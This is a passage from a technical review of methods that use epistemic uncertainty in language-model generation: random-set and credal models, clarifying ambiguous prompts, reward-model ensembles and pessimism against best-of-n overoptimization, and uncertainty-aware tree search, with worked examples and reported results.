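The belief in a set A is the total mass of the sets that lie entirely inside A. Its plausibility is the total mass of the sets that share at least one token with A:

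Bel(A) = Σ m(B) over all B inside A

Pl(A) = Σ m(B) over all B that overlap A

| Token | Belief | Plausibility | Probability if each set's mass is shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 1 | 0.72 |
| b | 0 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| c | 0 | 0.2 | 0.07 |

The credal set contains every ordinary distribution that gives each set of tokens a probability between its belief and its plausibility. Here it includes (1, 0, 0), where a gets all the shared mass, and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), where a gets none of it. Because the bounds also apply to sets, b and c together can't have more than 0.5, although their separate plausibilities add up to 0.7.

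A decoder that has to pick one token usually needs a single distribution. The standard choice is the pignistic probability, named after the Latin word for a bet and shown in the last column. For a, it is 0.5 + 0.3/2 + 0.2/3, or about 0.72.

### Random-set language models

Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Random-Set Large Language Models*, fine-tuned language models to predict belief functions. To show why, they use the sentence "Joe likes to play", which could continue with "baseball" or "basketball". Their model can put a mass of 1 on the set {baseball, basketball} if it has no information about which sport Joe likes, or 0.5 on each word if it has evidence that he likes both equally. An ordinary model would have to give each word a probability of 0.5 in both cases.

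A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ subsets, so the model can use only a tiny fraction of them. Mubashar and colleagues choose the subsets by grouping tokens with similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the tokens' meanings) into 8,000 clusters. The model then predicts a belief for each cluster and each single token, 40,000 numbers in all. The clusters include {cattle, sheep} and {quiet, calm, quietly}. Most have between two and four members, but the largest has 162, including punctuation marks and symbols.

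This selection limits the kinds of uncertainty that the model can represent. The clusters don't overlap, so if Lyon and Turin are in different clusters, the model can't put mass on the set {Lyon, Turin}. Mass on a set such as {quiet, calm, quietly} mostly reflects uncertainty about wording, which can be present even when the content is certain.

The model predicts a belief for each set separately. In training, the target belief is 1 if the set contains the true next token and 0 otherwise, and a binary cross-entropy loss penalises the distance from this target. The mass of a cluster is the belief in the cluster minus the beliefs in its members. Two smaller loss terms discourage negative masses and masses that add up to more than 1.

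These targets don't teach the model when to be undecided. Suppose the same text continues with "baseball" half the time and "basketball" the other half. The loss is lowest when the beliefs equal these frequencies, which means 0.5 for each word and 1 for the pair. The pair's own mass is then 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The same calculation works for any frequencies, so a perfectly fitted model puts no mass on clusters. A model puts mass there only when its fit is imperfect, for instance because it has learned that a sport comes next but not which one. That may happen more often when data is scarce, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

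### How the next token is picked

To generate text, the model converts its belief values into masses, divides each cluster's mass equally among its tokens, and picks the token with the highest total. If some masses are negative, it can set them to zero and assign any missing mass to the whole vocabulary before dividing.

Suppose a model assigns a belief of 0.40 to "horse", 0.35 to "cattle" and 0.05 to "sheep", and a mass of 0.20 to the set {cattle, sheep}. Splitting the set's mass equally between its two members gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, so the model writes "cattle". An ordinary model that predicted these three probabilities directly would also write "cattle", even though it has no set mass to divide.

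The decoder reduces the credal set to one distribution before it chooses a token, so the width of the set (the gap between a token's plausibility and its belief) has no effect of its own on the choice. Mubashar and colleagues only report the width as a measure of uncertainty. The method is meant to distinguish the two versions of the sentence about Joe, but both produce the same text.

A decoder could take the width into account by ranking tokens by belief or by plausibility. In the example, a cautious decoder would choose "horse", which has the highest belief, while a decoder that favours uncertain options would choose "cattle", which has the highest plausibility, 0.55. Mubashar and colleagues test neither rule.

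### Results on two question-answering tasks

The tests used CoQA, where the model answers questions about a story in its own words, and OBQA, where it answers multiple-choice science questions that come with a helpful fact. Mubashar and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary and a random-set version of each model in the same way. For CoQA, they measured how similar the answer was to the correct one, with 1 being a perfect match.

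| Model | CoQA similarity, ordinary | CoQA similarity, random-set | OBQA accuracy, ordinary | OBQA accuracy, random-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 0.69 | 0.71 | 83.2% | 89.6% |
| Mistral-7b | 0.67 | 0.72 | 91.6% | 93.0% |
| Phi-2 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 87.6% | 91.8% |

The random-set versions are better every time, but the CoQA gains depend on the number of clusters. With 2,000, 4,000 or 16,000 clusters instead of 8,000, the random-set Llama2 scored 0.67, 0.68 and 0.66, all below the ordinary model's 0.69. The OBQA gains are larger, at least for Llama2, which gained 6.4 points, or 32 questions out of 500. It isn't clear that the sets caused them, because the random-set versions also use a different loss. Training a model with the new loss but no clusters would separate the two effects.

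Mubashar and colleagues tested the width as a warning sign by giving Llama2 mismatched inputs, such as a question about a different story. The average width rose from 0.13 to 0.28 on CoQA and from 0.00 to 0.02 on OBQA. The ordinary model's entropy also rose, from 0.39 to 0.90 on CoQA and from 0.75 to 1.10 on OBQA. Relative to the spread of the scores, the two measures separate normal inputs from mismatched ones about equally well on CoQA, and entropy does slightly better on OBQA. The width of 0.00 on normal OBQA questions suggests that the model had practically become an ordinary one on that dataset, although it still got about 10% of the answers wrong.

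### Bounds from five adapters

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) gets its probability bounds from an ensemble of five low-rank adapters trained on the same frozen model. The adapters differ in their random sample of the data, their learning rate or size, and the parts of the network they change. An answer's lower probability is the smallest that any adapter gives it, and its upper probability is the largest. The credal set consists of all weighted averages of the five adapters' distributions.

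Under a rule called interval dominance, the system returns a single answer only if that answer's lower probability is higher than the upper probability of every alternative. Otherwise it returns all the answers except those whose upper probability is below another answer's lower probability.

Suppose two adapters give three answers these probabilities:

| Answer | Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 | Average | Lower | Upper |
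|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| y | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| z | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

Averaging favours x. The highest lower probability is 0.3, for y. All three answers have upper probabilities above 0.3, so the system returns all of them.

For multiple-choice questions, one pass through each adapter is enough, because the first token of the answer is its letter. For longer answers, the adapters can differ on the first token even when they agree on the answer. In one such case, a CoQA question about what people make for Diwali, one adapter gave "special" a probability of 0.94 as the first word and another gave it 0.03, because the second gave a higher probability to "Special" with a capital letter. The rule therefore couldn't select a first token.

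The system therefore also compares complete answers by meaning:

1. It builds candidate answers token by token and records every adapter's probability for each one. It drops a partial answer if its upper probability falls below the lower probability of some finished answer, and it keeps at most eight partial answers at a time.
2. It asks every adapter whether two candidates give the same answer to the question, and groups them only if all the adapters say yes.
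3. It adds up each adapter's probabilities within a group.
4. It works out how much probability each adapter gives to answers that the search never wrote out, and adds this amount to that adapter's total for every group before taking the upper bound.
5. It applies the interval dominance rule to the groups. It also requires the winner's lower probability to be at least as high as the largest amount of unexplored probability.

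In the Diwali example, the search found five wordings, and the adapters classified them all as having the same meaning. The group's lower probability was 0.78, and no adapter assigned more than 0.22 to unexplored answers, so the system committed to this answer, which was correct.

### Whether disagreement changes the text

Disagreement between the adapters affects the search, because an answer's upper probability determines whether the search continues it. In the tests with five adapters, the search always reached its limit of eight partial answers and kept those with the highest upper probabilities. A continuation with a probability of 0.6 under one adapter and 0 under the other four (an average of 0.12) therefore ranks above one with 0.5 under all five. The method meets the test set out at the start of the report for using epistemic uncertainty during generation.

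Disagreement among the adapters has a more limited effect on the final answer. It can stop the system from answering, but it can't make the system commit to a different candidate from the one that averaging would choose. This is because, when the system commits, every adapter ranks the winner first among the candidates, so their average does too. A continuation that only one adapter favours has a lower probability of 0, so it can't win and can only prevent another answer from winning.

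Manchingal and colleagues stress that the rule needs no tuned threshold, but in practice it behaves much like a threshold of one half. If a meaning's lower probability, the lowest that any adapter gives it, is above 0.5, every other meaning must be below 0.5 under every adapter, so the system commits. If it is below 0.5, the system can commit only if the remaining probability is split among several meanings. A rule that only required a lower probability of at least 0.5 made the same decision on all but 9 of 2,250 questions.

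In the experiments, this method searches for probable answers, and the random-set model always takes the top token. Neither draws tokens at random, so the results don't show how to account for epistemic uncertainty while keeping the ordinary variety of generated text.

### How often the credal system answers, and how well

The tests used versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the range over the three models for questions with free-form answers. TriviaQA is a collection of trivia questions, which the models answered with and without a passage containing the answer. The last column is the accuracy if the system always gave the answer with the highest lower probability.

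| Test | Questions answered | Accuracy of those answers | Accuracy if it always answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 31–48% | 91–96% | 74–78% |
| CoQA with the wrong story | 4–8% | 22–33% | 12–14% |
| TriviaQA without a passage | 24–46% | 95–96% | 56–77% |
| TriviaQA with a passage | 1–6% | 94–100% | 76–86% |

The system is reliable when it answers, and it mostly stops answering when the story is wrong. But when trivia questions come with a passage, it answers hardly any of them, although its best guess is usually right. Manchingal and colleagues attribute this to formatting, because one adapter writes its answers in lower case while the others use capitals. This spreads the probability over many spellings, and the search leaves about 80% of it unexplored. The wide bounds therefore reflect disagreement about spelling as well as any lack of knowledge.

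On the multiple-choice questions, the system committed to an answer 73–91% of the time, and about 91–98% of those answers were correct. When Manchingal and colleagues replaced the helpful fact in OBQA, the system committed 65–71% of the time, down from 87–92%.

They also sorted the multiple-choice questions into groups by confidence and checked whether each group's accuracy lay between its average bounds. It did in 24 of 30 groups. However, the intervals were wide, with average widths of 0.40 to 0.48, which made it easier for the accuracy to fall within them. The most confident group contained more than half of the questions in each of the six tests, and in four of those tests its accuracy was one or two points below the lower bound.

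The fairest comparison for the bounds is an ensemble that averages the predictions of the same five adapters. The next table gives each method's accuracy on the 80% of questions it is most confident about. The averaged ensemble uses entropy to measure confidence.

| Test | Llama, credal / averaged | Gemma, credal / averaged | Qwen, credal / averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 84.5% / 84.0% | 85.0% / 84.5% | 82.5% / 74.3% |
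| TriviaQA with a passage | 92.0% / 94.0% | 91.5% / 92.0% | 86.0% / 90.5% |
| TriviaQA without a passage | 86.5% / 85.0% | 84.5% / 83.5% | 62.0% / 66.0% |

The credal method wins five of the nine comparisons and loses four. Each test has 250 questions, so a gap of half a point is about one question. The method has a larger lead over the ordinary models, 5 to 7 points on CoQA, but those models weren't fine-tuned on the task, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bounds.

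When the method returns a set, averaging the ensemble would usually have produced the same one. For each question, Manchingal and colleagues took as many of the averaged ensemble's top answers as there were in the credal set. The two kinds of set contained the correct answer equally often in all nine tests. The researchers conclude that the rule's contribution is choosing how many answers to show.

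Agreement between the adapters doesn't mean that a request is safe. The Gemma system committed on 97% of harmful requests but only 38% of harmless ones, because its adapters had all inherited the same tendency to refuse.

### What the Epistemic AI programme hopes for

Both methods belong to a research programme called Epistemic AI. Its position paper, by Manchingal and colleagues, is the source of the pack-of-cards example in the introduction. They hope that models trained this way will be less likely to commit to false statements. They also expect that predicting sets of tokens will capture a broader range of plausible outputs when training data are scarce, and suggest that it could be especially useful in Japanese and Arabic, which have many synonyms. But if a model assigns mass to sets of synonyms, its measured epistemic uncertainty may be high even when only the wording of the answer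 is uncertain.

The position paper acknowledges two problems that affect the random-set results above. Ordinary question-and-answer data give one correct answer per question, and researchers don't yet know how to use such data to teach a model that other answers were possible. They also have no agreed way to evaluate language models that report their uncertainty.

Manchingal (2025) hopes for a "paradigm shift" towards systems that can detect when they lack knowledge. The doctoral thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* develops random-set networks mainly for classifying images, then adapts them to language models. Its results are mixed. Each method's score is the distance of its predictions from the truth plus a penalty for imprecision, weighted by a parameter λ, so lower is better. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, an ordinary ensemble treated as a credal set came first at every value of λ from 0.1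 to 0.9. The random-set network came first only at λ = 1, scoring 0.407, against 0.409 for a Bayesian network and 0.415 for the ensemble.

The random-set network did well at high λ because its predictions were nearly always precise, including the wrong ones. On images it misclassified, its average imprecision was 0.08, out of a maximum of about 2.3 for ten classes, compared with 1.57 for the ensemble. Such low imprecision would be expected from training on targets that always name a single class. However, the position paper reports that random-set and credal networks beat ensembles and Bayesian networks at recognising images unlike the training data, so even slight imprecision may be a useful signal.

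### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can reply that a distribution over distributions expresses the same ignorance. Let p be the probability that Joe's next game is baseball. Someone who knows that Joe plays both sports equally often puts all their probability on p = 0.5, while someone who knows nothing about Joe might consider every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. Both predict baseball with probability 0.5, but as with the rabbit-or-duck drawing, they respond differently to an observation. If Joe plays baseball, the first person still predicts 0.5 for the following game, while the second person now predicts 2/3.

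The position paper concedes that hierarchical Bayesian models, which place a distribution over distributions, can represent epistemic uncertainty, but objects that they take a lot of computation and that somebody has to choose the distribution. Even making every value equally likely gives different results depending on how one describes the problem. Suppose p is the probability of winning a baseball game and p² is the probability of winning two in a row. If all values of p are equally likely, there is a 50% chance that p² is below 0.25. If all values of p² are equally likely, that chance is 25%. A credal set can include both distributions, so nobody has to choose between them.

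But the random-set language model makes a similar choice when it picks a token. Suppose it puts all its mass on the set {baseball, basketball}. Sharing that mass equally gives each sport 0.5. If the set also contains the capitalized token "Basketball", each token gets 1/3, so the sport basketball gets 2/3. The prediction therefore depends on how the vocabulary is divided into tokens. The credal system avoids this step by returning several answers, but the user then has to choose between them.

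A credal set that allows every possible distribution over p also prevents learning. It includes, for example, one that puts all its probability on p = 0.001, and no number of baseball games will change that distribution's prediction. So the bounds on the probability for the next game stay practically at 0 and 1, however much data we collect. To learn anything about Joe, someone has to exclude some distributions in advance, which requires the same kind of judgement as choosing a prior.

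## Language models with uncertain prompts and uncertain reward models

A user's request may be ambiguous even if a language model's weights are perfect, and the score used to choose among the model's answers may be wrong. A sampler can account for both problems without changing the weights.

### Several readings of one request

"What is the capital of Georgia?" has two correct answers, Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the US state. If c stands for one reading of the request x, the probability of an output y is a sum over all readings:

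p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) p(y | x, c)

Suppose the country has a probability of 0.7 and the state 0.3, and the model knows both capitals. It then gives Tbilisi a probability of 0.7 and Atlanta 0.3, so the distribution over answers has an entropy of 0.88 bits.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, argue that this uncertainty is epistemic, because asking the user would reduce it. They measure the reducible part as the information gain:

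I(Y; C | x) = H[ p(y | x) ] − Σ p(c | x) H[ p(y | x, c) ]

This is the mutual information from the introduction, with readings in place of models. Each reading determines the capital, so the gain is the full 0.88 bits. If the user had asked for a random choice between Tbilisi and Atlanta, the entropy would be 1 bit and clarification would not reduce it. "Is the capital of Georgia north of the equator?" also has two readings, but the answer is yes under both, so the gain is zero.

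The sampler can respond to the ambiguity by blending the readings, committing to one, or asking the user which is meant. If it blends them at every token with fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a paragraph about the capital might name Tbilisi and then give the population of Atlanta. Updating the weights after each token would prevent this, and an ordinary language model can do something similar because it conditions on its own earlier text. The sampler can also blend the readings by covering both in one answer, which works for two city names but not for a long program with ten possible specifications.

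When a request has two possible readings with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, a sampler that always picks the more likely one is wrong 30% of the time. If it instead picks a reading at random in proportion to the probabilities, it is wrong 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). Picking at random makes more sense when the user sees several answers.

Asking the user gives the sampler new evidence, which its own tokens can't provide. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. Asking then has an expected score of 0.9, compared with 0.7 for answering "Tbilisi" straight away. If the country had a probability of 0.95, answering would have an expected score of 0.95 and would be better than asking.

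Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use the formula to compare earlier systems. Zhang and Choi (2023) simulate what the user might have meant and measure the entropy of the pooled answers. This is the total entropy, so it would also be high for the random choice between two cities. Hou and others (2024) subtract the entropy that remains under each reading, and their measure detected ambiguous questions better than total entropy did. They call the difference aleatoric because the ambiguity is in the data, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that a user can remove the ambiguity with one reply. Kobalczyk and others (2025) select the clarifying question with the highest expected gain over the user's possible replies.

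That average is important because a system that selects the answers as well as the questions also selects an interpretation of the user's prompt. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also suggest searching for the clarification that leaves the least entropy, and say it could consist of questions together with their answers. If the model were less uncertain about the country than about the state, this search would select the country, even if the user meant the state.

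The same formula applies to unreliable retrieved text. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to Lyon as someone's birthplace and 0.2 to Turin, and a retrieved page lists Turin. If the sampler gives a weight of 0.6 to trusting the page and 0.4 to ignoring it, the probability of Turin is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. Adding the page to the prompt instead lets the network determine these weights. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues discuss a study by Du and others (2024) that measures how much added text changes a model's answers about a person or place. A large change suggests the model's own knowledge is weak, but it doesn't show that the added text is correct.

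Their paper argues for a framework and reports no experiments of its own. It acknowledges that someone has to list the possible sources of uncertainty in advance, and that real clarifications are expensive to collect. Simulated readings are cheaper, but the language model generates them and may never produce the one the user intended.

### Why the best of many samples can be a bad one

The second problem is the score given by the reward model, a network trained on human judgements to predict how good a response is. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes best-of-n sampling as one of the basic ways to use such a model. The language model writes n answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

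A high score can mean that the answer is good or that the reward model overrates it. More samples make both kinds of answer easier to find. Suppose a language model writes poor answers 90% of the time and good ones 9.9% of the time, and the reward model correctly scores them 0.2 and 0.8. The remaining 0.1% are worthless, but they contain a flaw that the reward model misses, so it scores them 1. The system then returns these answers:

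| Samples | Poor | Good | Worthless but scored 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 64.1% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 94.6% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general bound with the same shape. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, the expected shortfall compared with an ideal sampler is at most about

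C log(1/ε) / n + √(nε²)

Here ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the language model's ordinary output. C measures how much more often the ideal sampler produces its answers than the language model does. In the example, C is about 10 for a sampler that produces only good answers. As n grows, the first term falls because good answers become easier to find, but the second term grows because answers the reward model overrates also become easier to find. In the example ε² is 0.001, so the second term reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, at n = 1,000.

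Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall does grow this way, so the second term isn't just a weakness of the proof. The best n depends on C and ε, which differ from prompt to prompt and are seldom known to the user.

### Penalising disagreement among reward models

One remedy is to score each answer with several reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways to combine the scores R₁ to R_k:

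- the mean;
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimization;
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose three reward models give answer x scores of 9, 9 and 2, and answer y scores of 6, 6 and 6. Ranking by the mean puts x first, with 6.67 against 6. Ranking by the minimum puts y first, with 6 against 2. Ranking by the mean minus λ times the variance also puts y first when λ = 0.5, because the variance of x's scores is 10.9, which lowers its score to 1.2, while y's stays at 6.

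The third rule's choice depends on the scale of the scores. If we divide them all by ten, x has a mean of 0.667 and a variance of 0.109, and its penalised score at λ = 0.5 is 0.612. Answer y scores 0.6, so the rule now picks x. Rescaling doesn't change which answer has the highest minimum, but the minimum can rule out an excellent answer if a single reward model scores it too low.

Which answer is better depends on why the third model gave x a 2. If it detected an error that the others missed, y is better. If each model is equally likely to be right, x has the higher expected reward. But when x is the top scorer among thousands of candidates, the two 9s are more likely to be mistakes, because selecting the top scorer favours overrated answers. Thompson sampling would draw one reward model at random and choose the answer it scores higher, so it would select x two thirds of the time. This is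 useful if someone will check the answer and update the posterior.

Coste and colleagues used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and ensembles of five reward models, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters each. A reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human judges, labelling the training data and later measuring the true quality of the chosen answers. In one version, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels because human judges often disagree at about that rate.

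Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples. With the 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final quality over the average single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy (the largest gain reported in the abstract is 70%). With noisy labels, quality eventually fell as n grew if the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the mean, but not if they were combined using the minimum or a variance penalty. All three rules produced large gains, so averaging probably accounts for much of the improvement and the penalty mainly prevents the later decline.

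In best-of-n, the language model generates every candidate as usual, so disagreement among the reward models affects the result only after sampling. Coste and colleagues also used the ensembles to train the language model with reinforcement learning. During this training, the two cautious rules reduced the exploitation of reward model errors, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model.

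### Errors that all the reward models share

A penalty on disagreement has no effect on mistakes that all the reward models make. If a third answer, z, has an error that none of the models can detect and so scores 9, 9 and 9, all three rules select it.

The five reward models of Coste and colleagues were likely to make the same mistakes because they started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same labels, including the flipped ones. Only the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data differed. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) tested how much these similarities matter, both for training language models and for choosing among finished answers. Ensembles whose members had separate pretraining runs generalised better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single reward models. But separate pretraining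 didn't eliminate the exploitation of errors, because the members still made similar errors.

Averaging several reward models does not remove the errors they share. Suppose each model's score has a shared error with variance 1 and an individual error with variance 1, for a total error variance of 2. Averaging five models lowers the total to 1.2, and no number of models can lower it below 1. The disagreement among the models reflects only their individual errors.

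*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three separate reward models with a single model that has three output heads, using each approach to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The two did about equally well, and the single model takes less computation. The result may also mean that the separate models had nearly as many errors in common as the heads, which share the rest of their network.

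### Pessimism with one reward model

Huang and colleagues don't use an ensemble. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how far the choice can move away from the language model's ordinary output. It aims to sample from

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · max( 0, ( r(x, y) − λ ) / β ),

where p₀ is the original language model, r is the reward model's score and β sets the degree of caution. The number λ has a different role here from the penalty above: it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers that score below λ get zero probability, and the others gain probability in proportion to how far they exceed it.

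The procedure draws n answers and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through the answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to its multiplier (the second factor in the formula), and returns the first it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one extra sample from the original model.

With β = 0.05 in the earlier example, λ is 0.302. Poor answers score below this, so they get zero probability. A good answer becomes (0.8 − 0.302)/0.05, or about 10, times as likely, and a worthless answer with a score of 1 becomes about 14 times as likely. The sampler then returns good answers 98.6% of the time and worthless ones 1.4% of the time. Drawing more samples brings it closer to these figures, whereas best-of-n returns worthless answers nearly every time as n grows.

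Huang and colleagues prove that with the right β the shortfall is at most about √(Cε²), and that no method with the same information can do better in general. Choosing this β requires knowing C and ε, but even with a poor β, the result doesn't get steadily worse as n grows.

They tested the method on Phi-3-Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, using four reward models and a budget of 8,192 samples. The table gives the percentage improvement in accuracy over the original model, first for the pessimistic method and then for best-of-n. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, the MMLU questions cover mathematics and chemistry, and MATH contains harder competition problems.

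| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The pessimistic method beats best-of-n in eight of the twelve comparisons, but only its lead with the weakest reward model on GSM8K is clearly larger than the margin of error. The setup also favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues used the best β in each case but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. A smaller n might have removed much of the difference. Huang and colleagues suspect that tasks with only right and wrong answers suit best-of-n, and that the gap would be larger if whole proofs were judged.

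This method handles epistemic uncertainty only indirectly. It treats two answers with the same score and original probability alike, even if the reward model was trained on thousands of answers like one and none like the other. An ensemble of reward models could distinguish them, as long as its members didn't all make the same error on the unfamiliar answer.

### Searching step by step

For long reasoning problems, a system can score partial answers to decide which ones to continue. A process reward model scores each one, usually by estimating the chance that it will lead to a correct result. Beam search, for example, generates several next steps for each of a few partial answers and keeps the best-scoring results. Uncertainty about the scores can therefore change what the language model writes next.

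Search also creates more chances for scoring errors to harm the result. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* describes the same problem as in best-of-n. With more computation, the search reaches unfamiliar partial answers that wrongly receive high scores.

*Tree of Uncertain Thoughts Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early method that ranks partial answers by v/u, their estimated value divided by its uncertainty. This can rank a poor partial answer above a promising one because the poor one's low value is more certain. For example, a partial answer with a value of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.3 scores 3, while one with a value of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.05 scores 4, so the search would continue from the second.

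Yu, Li and Wang (2025) use Thompson sampling instead. Their value model produces a distribution of plausible values for each partial answer, and the search draws from these distributions to choose which partial answers to continue. The search may therefore continue a partial answer whose value is uncertain, even if its average value is low.

Yu and colleagues developed the method because ordinary value-guided search loses its advantage over generating answers without search as the number of samples grows, and eventually does worse. They attribute this to value models that become unreliable on unfamiliar reasoning. On GSM8K, with 16 samples per problem, their method found at least one correct answer for 90.5% of problems, compared with 85.8% for ordinary value-guided search. Beating the same number of answers generated without search is a harder test.

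### Checking uncertain scores again

*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) leaves dropout on in the process reward model and scores each partial answer several times. In one real case, an incorrect step scored 0.85 and a correct one 0.76, but the variance between passes was much higher for the incorrect step (0.032) than for the correct one (0.001).

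At each step, the search does the following:

1. It scores every partial answer with seven dropout passes and calculates the mean and the spread.
2. It marks an answer as uncertain if the spread exceeds a threshold.
3. It adds a bonus to the mean of each uncertain answer. If the result comes within 0.04 of the best mean among the other answers, or exceeds it, the answer qualifies for more passes.
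4. It generates new steps from all the answers, with more for those that have high means.

The bonus is 0.3 × √(2 ln t / K), where t is the reasoning step number and K is the number of passes. It doesn't include the spread, so after the first seven passes every answer has the same bonus. The system uses the spread only to determine which answers it may score again. After that, it divides new steps based on the means alone.

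In the example, if extra passes leave the means at 0.85 and 0.76, the incorrect step still gets about 61% of the new steps at the setting Song and colleagues use. Subtracting one standard deviation from each score would lower them to 0.67 and 0.73 and rank the correct step first. But a penalty would also hurt correct steps that are unfamiliar to the process reward model, and Song and colleagues want to rescue those steps.

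They prove that ignoring uncertainty can cause a loss of accuracy proportional to the number of reasoning steps T, while their rule limits the loss to roughly √(T ln T) if the number of passes increases as the reasoning proceeds. The proof assumes that the process reward model's plausible versions are right on average. If they all overrate the same kind of step, more passes give a more precise estimate of the wrong score. Dropout variants can share errors in this way because they come from a single trained network.

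The experiments combined five language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and three process reward models with 1.5 or 7 billion. Averaged over all 15 pairs and budgets of 4 to 256 candidate answers, the method solved 70.6% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 68.8% for DORA, the best competing method. On AIME24, a harder set of 30 problems, it solved 15.9% compared with DORA's 13.6%, a difference of less than one problem on average. A version with a learned controller, which adjusts the thresholds and budgets during the search, solved 17.4% of AIME24 and about 72.4% of MATH according to the paper's table (73.7% according to its text). Song and colleagues trained the controller on other MATH problems with known answers, so this version's lead doesn't come from uncertainty alone.

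They also removed the uncertainty estimate for three of the pairs. The table gives the accuracy on MATH without and with it.

| Language model and process reward model | Fixed rules | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Qwen-Math | 85.6% / 87.7% | 85.5% / 88.8% |
| Qwen 7B, Math-Shepherd | 80.4% / 84.7% | 82.2% / 86.5% |
| Llama 8B, Math-Shepherd | 57.7% / 64.5% | 61.0% / 66.6% |

These are the strongest gains from epistemic uncertainty in this group of methods, but part of them may come from averaging. The version with fixed rules uses a single score for each partial answer when it runs without the uncertainty estimate, but uses the mean of at least seven scores when it runs with the estimate. The protein experiments of Jain and colleagues had the same ambiguity. Comparing against a version that averages seven passes and ignores their spread would separate the two effects.

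*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) distinguishes a process reward model's own uncertainty from uncertainty about the language model that will continue the answer. A strong model may be able to finish a partial solution that a weak one can't, so the same score can be too high for the model in use. The paper proposes a correction for each kind of uncertainty and uses the expected value of the resulting belief as the step's score. It reports more accurate scores and better search results on problems that combine text and images.

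### Fine-tuning language models as flow networks

Flow-network training changes the language model itself, whereas the methods so far change how a system selects from its output. The trained model generates each text with a probability proportional to a reward. In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), this reward is an unnormalised posterior probability, as in Deleu and colleagues' work on causal graphs.

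For example, suppose we know a question and its answer but not the reasoning between them. The reward for a piece of reasoning can be the probability that a language model gives to the reasoning and the answer together. The variety of the samples then expresses uncertainty about the missing reasoning, but the language model's weights are fixed, and any errors in its probabilities carry over to the samples.

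Later work uses similar objectives to make reasoning more varied. *FlowRL* (2025) matches the distribution of rewards, because ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few kinds of solution. *GFlowRL* (2026) drops the extra network that earlier training of this kind needed to estimate the total reward Z. It trained models with up to 235 billion parameters, a size at which *FlowRL* failed to converge. A model with 14 billion parameters reached a rating of 2048 on Codeforces, a programming contest site.

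Proportional sampling limits the damage from a wrong score. In the example with poor, good and worthless answers, suppose the target is the original probability multiplied by the reward. Worthless answers make up only 0.4% of the samples, but good ones make up only 30%. Raising the reward to a power above 1 would increase the share of good answers, but the share of worthless ones would grow faster because their score is higher. In both cases, the shares don't depend on how uncertain the scores are.

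To account for uncertainty about the reward, a trainer could use the mean score of several reward models minus a penalty for disagreement, as in the flow networks trained on adjusted rewards. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues instead trained separate small networks on different versions of a process reward, which keeps the uncertainty available for sampling. Doing the same with a 14-billion-parameter model would mean fine-tuning it once for every plausible reward. Contest programming would also be a poor test, because running a program against known cases gives a fairly reliable reward. Reward uncertainty matters more for tasks such as summarising a medical record, where people have to judge the summary's quality.

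## Diffusion and flow-matching models guided by their own uncertainty

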